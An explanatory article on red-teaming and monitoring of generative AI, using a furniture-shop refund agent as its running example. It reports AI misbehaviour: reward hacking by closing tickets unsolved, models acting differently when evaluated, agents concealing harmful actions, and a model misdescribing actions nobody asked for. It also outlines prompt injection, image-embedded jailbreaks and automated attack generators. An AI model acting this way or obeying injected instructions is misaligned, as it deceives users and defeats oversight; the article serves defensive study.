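# Red-teaming and traffic monitoring of generative AI: how they find vulnerabilities and what they miss

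## What red-teaming and traffic monitoring are

Red-teaming and traffic monitoring are two ways of looking for vulnerabilities in generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail, with its owner's consent or under published rules, so that the owner can fix what they find. In monitoring, the developer or operator records what the system does in training, internal use or live service, and software or staff search the record for signs of trouble. A vulnerability is a weakness in a model, or in the system around it, that can lead to harm. Attackers can exploit a vulnerability, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that someone can also trigger one by accident.

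Suppose an online furniture shop buys access to a language model from an AI developer and builds a customer-service agent on it. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, step after step. This one opens an email, looks up the order, issues a refund if one is due and sends a reply. A red-teamer working for the shop writes emails meant to trick the agent into refunding an order that never existed. A monitor reads the agent's real correspondence and flags any refund without a matching order. The red-teamer can find the weakness before the shop loses money, but only if she thinks of the trick. If nobody at the shop thinks of it, the monitor can still catch it, but usually after a customer has used it.

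### Origins of the term

The term "red-teaming" comes from wargames. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems.

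Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, years before chatbots were widely used. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team began with conventional security flaws and with inputs that fool older machine-learning models. The first sizeable red-teaming studies on language models came in 2022, when Anthropic researchers recruited people to attack a chatbot and DeepMind researchers used one language model to attack another. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

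The term entered US federal policy in October 2023, when President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples ranged from discriminatory outputs to misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is broader than the usual security meaning because the testing need not involve an attack. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. Under a later order, number 14409 of June 2026, companies can choose whether to take part in federal review of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

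People in the field still disagree about what counts as red-teaming. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, and one, a security practitioner, said that his peers do not accept tests of fairness or transparency as red-teaming. In most of the exercises that Singh and colleagues describe, an organiser gives a group of critical thinkers access to the system and invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, then analyses the results to reduce that behaviour and to test future models. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and research and concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

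### Benchmarks, penetration tests and filters

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, used to compare models. The furniture shop might run 500 stock complaints through three candidate models and buy the one that handles the most correctly. A red-teamer works without a fixed list and changes her next email based on the agent's reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Their team often works on capabilities so new that nobody has defined their harms yet, and it helps to write the definitions.

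In one definition from the *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under set constraints. At the furniture shop, they might look for a way into the mail server. A security red team has a wider brief. Under NIST's control on red-team exercises, which the website ATO Pathways reproduces, the team also tests how well the organisation defends itself and may approach staff by phone or in person. AI red-teaming also covers failures that breach no security feature. If an agent invents a 60-day returns policy, a red-teamer would record that as a finding, which is one documented failure with the input, the output, the conditions and a severity rating.

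A content filter checks one message at a time and either blocks it or lets it through. Many filters are classifiers, models that sort their input into categories; one might sort the agent's outgoing emails by whether they contain another customer's address. A monitor can run the same classifier, but its flags go into a record or to a reviewer, who can compare many messages and notice that one account has asked for eleven different addresses in a week. The filter is a safeguard, a measure that prevents or blocks harmful behaviour, and red-teamers treat it as part of the target.

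*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "monitoring" more broadly, to mean any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. It distinguishes six kinds, ranging from checking whether the system still works as intended to measuring its large-scale effects on people. Traffic monitoring looks only at what passes through the system, but it starts earlier, because developers also watch models that are still in training or that only their own staff can use.

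### The model and the system around it

The model is a large file of numerical weights, plus the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. The shop's customers always deal with the model as part of a system, which also contains the shop's standing instructions to the model, the tools for email and refunds, the documents that the software retrieves (the returns policy and past correspondence), the permissions that limit each tool, and the filters.

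In a post of August 2023, Microsoft described red-teaming both the bare model and the application. Testing the bare model shows early on how people could misuse it, which helps developers improve later versions. Testing the application covers the rest of the system; for Bing Chat, the scope was the entire search experience built on GPT-4. Neither kind of test can replace the other, because an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product if a filter stops it, and a test of the bare model cannot reveal a badly protected database. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues report, the red team used prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions and generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract private user data. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red-teaming tests only the model, though by its own account Microsoft's team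 also tests applications.

Prompt injection shows why the distinction matters for repairs. In prompt injection, a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a fraudster emails the furniture shop a complaint with a hidden line telling the agent to forward the last fifty orders to an outside address. If the model only drafted text for a clerk, the clerk would see an odd draft and delete it. But an agent with permission to send email leaks fifty customers' details. The developer could train the model to resist such instructions better, but that might not work. The shop could stop the agent from emailing addresses outside the customer file, and this attack would then fail even if the model still followed the hidden line.

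Many failures involve no attacker. For example, a customer writes about two orders in one email and the agent refunds the wrong one. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for this by recording an "actor" for each failure, who may be a scammer or a typical user. Red-teaming is better at finding failures caused by scammers, because red-teamers are good at looking for tricks and don't write the way tired customers do. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." That is probably too strong, but live traffic does have the advantage of including many normal users.

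### One product from training to live operation

**Training.** The developer trains the model before the shop can try it. At this stage, only the developer's staff can examine the model, and they can see more than anyone will later: the training data, the model's attempts at practice tasks, and its internal numerical states, which they can read with small classifiers called activation probes. Training may include reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score counts closed support tickets, the model may learn to close tickets without solving anything. Staff are more likely to notice this if the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. For example, the model might write, "The customer hasn't replied, so marking this as solved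 will count." That reveals far more than the closed ticket alone, though the written reasoning isn't guaranteed to match the computation behind the action. The developer can still change everything at this stage, including the data, the scoring rule and the weights.

**Internal use.** Next, the developer's employees use the model in their own work, and the shop tries its agent on a test mailbox. The developer can read its employees' full sessions. The shop sees its own trial emails, the replies, the tool calls, and whatever reasoning the developer's service returns. Red-teamers can now attack the assembled product. The developer can still retrain the model, but that takes time, while the shop can rewrite its instructions, remove a tool or drop the project. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team start long before this stage, by asking whether the job needs AI at all. For the shop, one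 such question is whether the agent should ever send a refund without a clerk's approval.

After **release**, far more people can examine the agent, but most of them, including customers, outside researchers and attackers, see only the replies to their own emails. The developer normally doesn't change the weights of a released version and puts improvements into the next one. If it has published the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies. The shop has more options, such as opening the agent to one customer in a hundred at first and still requiring the clerk to approve large refunds.

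**Live operation.** The agent's work now generates production traffic, the conversations and tasks of real users. The shop has the fullest record of this traffic, if it has chosen to keep one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend logging not only inputs and replies but also which documents the system retrieved, what the model passed to each tool, which actions a user approved, and which model version was running. Without the retrieved documents, the shop could not tell a prompt injection from a plain mistake, because both can lead to the same wrong refund. The developer has the traffic that crosses its servers, but privacy law and its contract with the shop limit what its staff may read. The quickest repairs are now to change the system's instructions, retrieval filters, permissions, or stored memories, or to return to an older model version, but these can't recall emails the agent has already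 sent.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release does not find every vulnerability. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently after release. Finally, the same input can produce different outputs.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

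A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the reply to a dishonest refund request opens with "Sorry" 97% of the time and "Certainly" 3% of the time. Each opening makes a different continuation likely, so a few people who send the same email may get a refund. Microsoft explains that this variation is deliberate because it allows a wider range of creative output. Developers also edit an application's standing instructions from week to week, so last month's test result may no longer hold even if the software always picks the most likely token.

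Traditional security testing is generally deterministic, so the same tool gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. With generative AI, a prompt that fails at the first attempt may succeed at a later one. Testers therefore run the same input repeatedly to estimate its elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a given behaviour each time the model's answer is sampled. If an email has a 1% chance of fooling an AI agent, ten trials will show no failures about 90% of the time.

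Testers more often publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test that the judge counts as successful. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure. A rate of 1% could mean that each of a hundred emails works once in a hundred tries, or that one email works every time and the other ninety-nine never do. In the second case, fraudsters could share the email that always works.

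### Measuring a monitor

Monitors can miss problems or raise false alarms, and four measures describe these errors. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 emails in a week, 20 of which are attempts to get at another customer's data. A classifier flags 100 emails, and 15 of them are real attempts. The base rate, which is how common the problem is in all traffic, is 0.2%.

| Measure | What it is | In this week |
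|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real problems that the monitor flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real problems | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags by mistake | 85 of 9,980, or about 0.9% |

Harmless emails outnumber the attempts by about 500 to one, so even with a false positive rate below 1%, 85 of the 100 emails flagged for review are harmless.

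Recall is the hardest of these to measure. The shop can work out precision by reading the 100 flagged emails, but to find the five attempts the classifier missed, somebody would have to read the other 9,900. It takes less work to have the red-teamers send 20 attempts of their own and count the flags, which gives the monitor's recall for the tricks the red-teamers thought of.

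## Red-teaming by people

Before anyone writes an attack, the organiser of a red-teaming exercise has to decide which harms to look for, who will look for them, and what the testers may access. These decisions rule out many findings. A tester who gets a week with an unfinished model and a list of forbidden words will report different failures from one who gets a month with the finished product.

### Choosing the harms and the attackers

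Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft first ask what could happen to people if the system failed, then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause that failure. The answer depends partly on what the model can do. A large model may follow malicious instructions in an encoding that a small model can't read, so trying that attack on the small model is probably a waste of time. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. The answer also depends on how the model is used, since a mistake in a summary of patient records can do far more harm than one in a short story.

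The organiser also decides whom the testers should imitate. In some operations, Microsoft's testers played users in distress, including one grieving a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would answer. A tester playing a scammer would not have started those conversations. If the furniture shop asks its red-teamer to test only for refund fraud, the red-teamer has no reason to check whether the agent gives one customer's address to another.

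Some organisers narrow the search much further. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it. One, a risk-management expert, had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous medical advice in polite language.

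### Choosing the testers

Testers who don't know the subject can miss a failure in a reply they are reading. Bullwinkel and colleagues let language models judge simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but they have brought in specialists for content that neither the team nor a model could assess. They name medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction as fields where a model's judgments are less reliable.

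Red-teamers are also limited by the languages they speak. *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025) reports that the team's members speak 17 languages. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three languages, although Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. It is not yet known whether this holds for languages with much less training text.

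Employees know the system best, but that knowledge can narrow their search for faults. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. Another recalled a manager who told testers to skip any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it. That instruction kept the testers from checking whether the engineers had done so.

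In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance to bring more outsiders into red-teaming. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join tests that require knowledge of a particular language, culture or technical field. Pistorius (2026), writing for the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) each report that their own university's lab received $25,000. The gifts come without conditions, so the labs may never examine a Microsoft product. The specialists seem more likely to find faults in Microsoft's products because they take part in the tests.

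### Granting access and time

Testers who have only the public interface work under the same conditions as an ordinary attacker. Whatever they find is a weakness in the real product, but a good filter can keep them from seeing that the model behind it is weak, so developers also test versions without the outer safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's own report on the model's safety and testing, explains that the company's jailbreak evaluations attack the main model alone and therefore measure only one layer of protection, while the released product adds classifiers and other safeguards.

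Testers with access to the model's internals can also search for attacks using gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would shift the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computing power and typically requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The furniture shop couldn't give testers this access because the developer keeps the weights.

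Short testing periods also limit what red-teamers find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on April 23, reports red-teaming aimed at cybersecurity and biology, plus feedback from nearly 200 partners who used the model early. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that one outside group, SecureBio, had eight days, from April 2 to April 9, to run its biology and biosecurity evaluations on two checkpoints (saved versions of a model in development). miclchen compiled these timelines with an AI model and spot-checked them, so the dates are less certain than the information in the card. The checkpoints that outsiders test can also differ from the released model.

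The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. Its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had provided, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. Because OpenAI provided the queries, the result doesn't show how the safeguards handle kinds of misuse that OpenAI left out.

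Other testers have had less time. According to miclchen, AISI had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. The longest window in miclchen's list of recent models was for GPT-5 in 2025, when the evaluation organisation METR got its first checkpoint four weeks before release. More than 70 experts from Microsoft's red team also tested GPT-5 over several weeks, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was hardly independent.

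### Probing and recording

Once testers have access, they attack, read the reply and adjust their next attempt. Bullwinkel and colleagues record each case in the same format. They name the system, the actor, the weakness and the impact, and describe the attack at three levels of detail: its broad stages (tactics), the methods used at each stage (techniques) and the exact steps for reproducing it (the procedure). Two of their published cases show how much the entries can vary.

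| Part of the record | Image test | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text and answers in text | An application that uses generative AI to process videos |
| Actor | A user with bad intentions | A user with bad intentions |
| Attack, in outline | Place the harmful request inside an image | Scan the services behind the application, then upload a malicious video file |
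| Weakness | Too little safety training | An outdated video component |
| Impact | Content that could aid illegal activity | Unauthorised access to internal resources |

In the image test, the model usually refused harmful requests that the testers typed, but it often complied when the same sort of request appeared as text in a picture. The flaw in the video application was in an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, rather than in the language model, so a tester with access only to the model would not have found it. The flaw let a malicious file make the server send requests to other machines on its internal network. The application's developers installed a newer version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources.

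Neither attack needed gradients, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, or better. One reason is that the model is only one part of the product, and an attacker can combine small weaknesses in several parts. Another is that jailbreaking most models was cheap when they wrote in January 2025, so attackers had little reason to pay for anything elaborate. They cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. They recommend trying simple attacks on the whole system first, because real attackers are more likely to use them. That advice could become outdated if developers manage to block the cheap methods, because attackers with enough money might then turn to expensive ones.

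### Rating, fixing and retesting

A conventional security flaw like the one in the video application is usually easy to reproduce and rate. Harmful content is harder to rate because testers may not know how often a prompt will produce it, why the prompt produced it, or whether everyone would consider it harmful. Microsoft's testers faced this problem when they tested an image generator for gender bias. They asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss would not have shown bias, since half the pictures in an unbiased set might show a man.

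The rating also depends on who triggers the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it. They are also developing guidelines for conversations with distressed users, together with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines include examples of acceptable and risky replies and a scale for how severe the possible harm is.

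Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams. For the Phi-3 models, the company used "break-fix cycles", which repeat attack and repair until a model withstands a wide range of attacks. The retest should include new attacks as well as the old ones, because a repair can introduce a new weakness and the developer may have trained the model on the attacks it failed. OpenAI reports that it reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra. Half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests come from an attacking program that OpenAI kept out of the training data.

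Bullwinkel and colleagues think these cycles of testing can raise the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain, but they don't expect them to end with a secure model. They advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted material can output anything, including any private information in its input.

### Public competitions

A developer can also open the test to the public, which brings in many more people than any company employs. Anthropic took an early step in this direction in 2022, when it recruited people to attack a chatbot for a research study. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. Both efforts tested chatbots, but more recent competitions have turned to agents, which can do damage through their tools.

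From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran such a competition with AISI. Other sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 simulated workplaces the organisers built, each with tools, rules and a forbidden outcome. In one, the attacker tries to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The agents ran on 22 models, and the organisers hid the models' names from participants. New tasks arrived each week. An automated judge gave the first verdict on each entry, and participants could appeal to human experts.

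Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour at least once. Instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in an average of 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. This suggests that the text of the furniture shop's incoming emails deserves more attention than a chat window would.

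Gray Swan's prizes totalled $171,800 and went to 161 people. They rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a model. Paying for the number of successes probably encourages participants to repeat an attack that works instead of looking for a new kind. Gray Swan also gave prizes for reporting over-refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. Without those prizes, the competition would have favoured models that refuse too much.

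In late 2025, Gray Swan held a follow-up competition with a harder task, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An attack now had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attack makes it mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored how well the reply hid it.

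This time 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants again broke every model, but success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks when the competition ended.

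Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on what a single hidden message can do, since participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real fraudster writing to the furniture shop would have to guess both. But the fraudster could also write again after seeing the reply and build up an attack over several turns, which the competition didn't allow.

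The results also depended on who took part. A few skilled participants had an outsized influence, and one person contributed all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical attacks. That family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Even a competition with hundreds of participants can depend on one person for its most important finding, although someone else might have had the same idea.

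The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with Gray Swan on the same data for *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI values competitions because people adapt their attacks to each target, which matters most for models that already resist well-known attacks. Gray Swan has continued to run competitions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty that pays testers for attacks on the versions of agents that customers use.

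### Inside companies, and the charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues warn of "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Part of their case, as Ren and colleagues summarise it, is that red-teaming lacks clear guidelines and reporting standards. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to set goals, base the tests on realistic threats, and commit in advance to reporting and repairs. Majumdar and colleagues similarly call red-teaming "performative" when nobody tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks the fixes.

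Ren and colleagues' interviews show how this can happen even when testers take the work seriously. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, sometimes just before release. Fixing a flaw in the basic design at that stage is expensive and causes delays. One tester recalled that his team had broken into the systems behind an AI weather service, paused its sensors and generated false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the fake reports might make good publicity. When they understood that the flaw was in the architecture and that the defenders couldn't fix it, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, referring to the defenders.

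The red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant, because regulators would go after the worst and being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

These accounts come from 17 people in one country, whom Ren and colleagues found through professional networks and personal introductions. More than half had under a year's experience. The accounts don't show how common such pressure is, but the incentives they describe would be familiar to any company with a launch date. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming earlier, while changes are still easy to make.

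Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their study partly in reply to such doubts. They grant that some scepticism is healthy, and respond with cases from their own work, including the repaired video application. They also reject the promise that critics find most misleading, that testing can make a system safe. But they don't say how many of their findings across the 100 products led to a repair, so an outsider can't tell whether the video case is typical.

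Competitions have been more open, which counts against the charge of theatre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to pay for an exercise whose published results showed failures in every model tested, and a company that only wanted to look safe could have done so for less money. After the successor competition, Gray Swan also gave participating developers the attacks on their own models, and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. This makes repairs possible but doesn't prove that anyone made them. The charge seems fair when a developer announces that it has red-teamed a model without saying who tested it, with what access, for how long, and what changed as a result.

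### Testers who handle disturbing material

Testing whether a model will produce violent or sexual material usually requires someone to look at its output. Majumdar and colleagues note that this work can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need mental-health support and procedures that allow people to step away from a task.

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and testers mostly relied on each other. One interviewee said their company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff to look after their own mental health. The strain was worst for those who worked with images and video, especially when they had to label graphic material for hours.

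The strain also affected who did the work. One woman said that men on her team had at first checked AI-generated pornography, until several found it disturbing and moved to other tasks or left. Managers thought women were less likely to quit and gradually gave them the work. Her account describes a team that lost experienced testers because nobody had dealt with the strain, but it covers only one company, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women.

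Automated tools could spare people some of this exposure, but one interviewee pointed out that developers train those tools on examples of harmful content, which people first have to look at and label.

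## Red-teaming by other models

Automated red-teaming repeats a human tester's routine far faster than any team could. One model, the generator, writes a test input. The target model answers, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. The score then guides the next input. In outline:

```
history = empty list
repeat until the budget runs out:
    input  = generator(goal, history)
    output = target(input)
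    score  = judge(goal, input, output)
    reward = score
    adjust the generator so that high-reward inputs become more likely
    add input, output and score to history
give the highest-scoring cases to people for review
```

At the furniture shop, the goal might be a refund for an order that never existed, and the judge could be a short program that checks whether the agent sent the money. Developers can train the generator with reinforcement learning. They can also use a method that uses less compute, in which they leave the generator's weights unchanged and show it some of its best earlier inputs as examples to imitate.

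### Why a generator repeats itself

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried several versions of this loop on a DeepMind chatbot. The language model that powered the chatbot also generated the questions. They gave it the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, judged the chatbot's replies and labelled 18,444 of them (3.7%) offensive.

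They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, using the judge's verdict as the reward. In the most successful version, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but most of the questions were variations on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of all the questions.

The reward makes this repetition likely. Suppose an email about a damaged wardrobe gets an undue refund half the time, while every other approach works one time in twenty. The generator gets the most reward by sending the wardrobe email every time. As training makes that email more common, the generator tries the other approaches less often and has fewer chances to improve them. The shop ends up with ten thousand emails that all reveal the same vulnerability.

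Perez and colleagues had tried to limit this by penalising the generator for writing too differently from the original model. A stronger penalty kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

### Rewarding novelty

A developer can also discourage repetition directly, by changing how the loop computes the reward:

```
novelty = 1 - similarity(input, most similar earlier input)
reward  = score × novelty
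```

An exact copy of an earlier input has a similarity of 1 and a novelty of 0, so it gets no reward even if it succeeds. A successful attack with a similarity of 0.4 keeps 60% of its reward. To compute similarity, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compare the embeddings.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model produce thousands of attack goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack had succeeded. For prompt injection, many goals were harmless but unrelated to the user's request, such as urging the user to exercise every day. The team then trained an attack generator to make several attempts at each goal in a row, and rewarded it when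 an attempt worked and differed from the earlier ones.

Two attacks can have different topics and still use the same trick. Beutel and colleagues noticed, for example, that their generator kept presenting requests for different harmful texts as satire. They therefore removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal before comparing attacks, which left mostly style and tactics. They also penalised length, because the generator could otherwise look original by adding random text, and multiplied the rewards together so that it couldn't score well while neglecting any of them.

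They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using much smaller generators without safety training. For jailbreaks, they got these results:

| How they prepared the generator | Success rate | Variety of style (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.05 |
| An earlier novelty reward, based on previous batches | 69% | 0.21 |
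| Individual goals, without the novelty reward | 89% | 0.31 |
| Individual goals and the novelty reward for style | 79% | 0.48 |

Adding the novelty reward to the individual goals raised variety from 0.31 to 0.48 and lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. That seems a good trade for a developer who wants to know about many weaknesses. For prompt injections, however, the same change raised variety from 0.56 to 0.62, which is well within the variation between training runs.

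The jailbreak generator's attacks also rarely met their assigned goals. Half of its reward for success depended on the assigned goal and half on whether the reply broke OpenAI's content rules in general, and it mostly learned to earn the second half. After training with the novelty reward, only 3% of attacks met their goal, compared with 15% without it. So the attacks became more varied in style, but the long list of goals widened the range of harms much less than intended.

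A variety score can also mislead. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite seemingly high variety scores. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that rewards based on past inputs can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. A generator may also learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of finding attacks that work on the target.

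### Scanners, generators and auditing agents

Training a generator takes expertise and computing power, so many teams start with a scanner, which sends the target a stored set of known attacks and checks the answers automatically. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak to teams that have just launched a chatbot and want to test it on hardware they already own. Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT can also send stored prompts, and it works as a generator when testers connect it to a model that writes new ones.

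A scanner's attacks stay the same, so it is useful for regression tests, which check after each update whether an old fault has come back. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to a particular defence against jailbreaks or prompt injections succeed far more often than fixed test sets suggest. After a passed regression test, the furniture shop knows only that the old fraudulent emails still fail, and a generator or a human red-teamer has to try reworded ones.

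Scanners and most generators test a single input or a short series, so they can miss failures that only appear in a longer scenario. For example, the shop may want to know what its agent would do if, halfway through a day's work, it found evidence that a manager was stealing from customers. An auditing agent can test this by inventing the manager, the emails and the accounts, then holding a long conversation with the shop's agent in that setting.

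### How a Petri audit works

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool for automated evaluation. Anthropic released it as free, open-source software in October 2025. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that in May 2026 Anthropic passed Petri's development to an independent nonprofit and released version 3.0.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. In the running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed is for the auditor to play a user near the start of a manic episode and see whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, defines any tools it may use and sends the first message. The user has been awake for two days and wants help planning a trip to Nevada, after emptying their savings that night.

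The target sees only what the auditor has written for it. After each reply, the auditor sends another message or, if the target has called a tool, makes up the result instead of running any code. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a gentler approach, such as asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned conversation. The second attempt helps show whether the target was responding to the warning signs or only to the most alarming words.

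When the conversation ends, the judge reads all of it and scores the target from 1 to 10 on a list of qualities, citing particular messages as evidence. In the Nevada example, it might give 6 for unprompted sycophancy because the target helped with the trip once the request sounded milder. The judge also scores the audit itself, such as whether the scenario was plausible and whether the auditor got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to check the audit's scores before trusting the target's. Researchers can then read the most striking conversations and revise the seed.

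Petri 3.0 also works with two companion tools from Meridian Labs. *Petri Bloom* turns a brief description of a behaviour into a set of seeds, so users don't have to write each one. *Petri Dish* runs the target inside software that real users have, such as the coding agent Claude Code, with that software's own instructions and tool definitions, but the auditor still invents the results of most tool calls.

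### What Petri has found

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best safety results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested newer models with 181 seeds, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 again stood out for deception, often because it did something nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when the user asked about it.

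Anthropic graded its own models in these trials, though it used auditors and judges from several companies to reduce bias. It also warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because a model's average depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Even the comparisons are based on invented scenarios, which may not match how people use the models.

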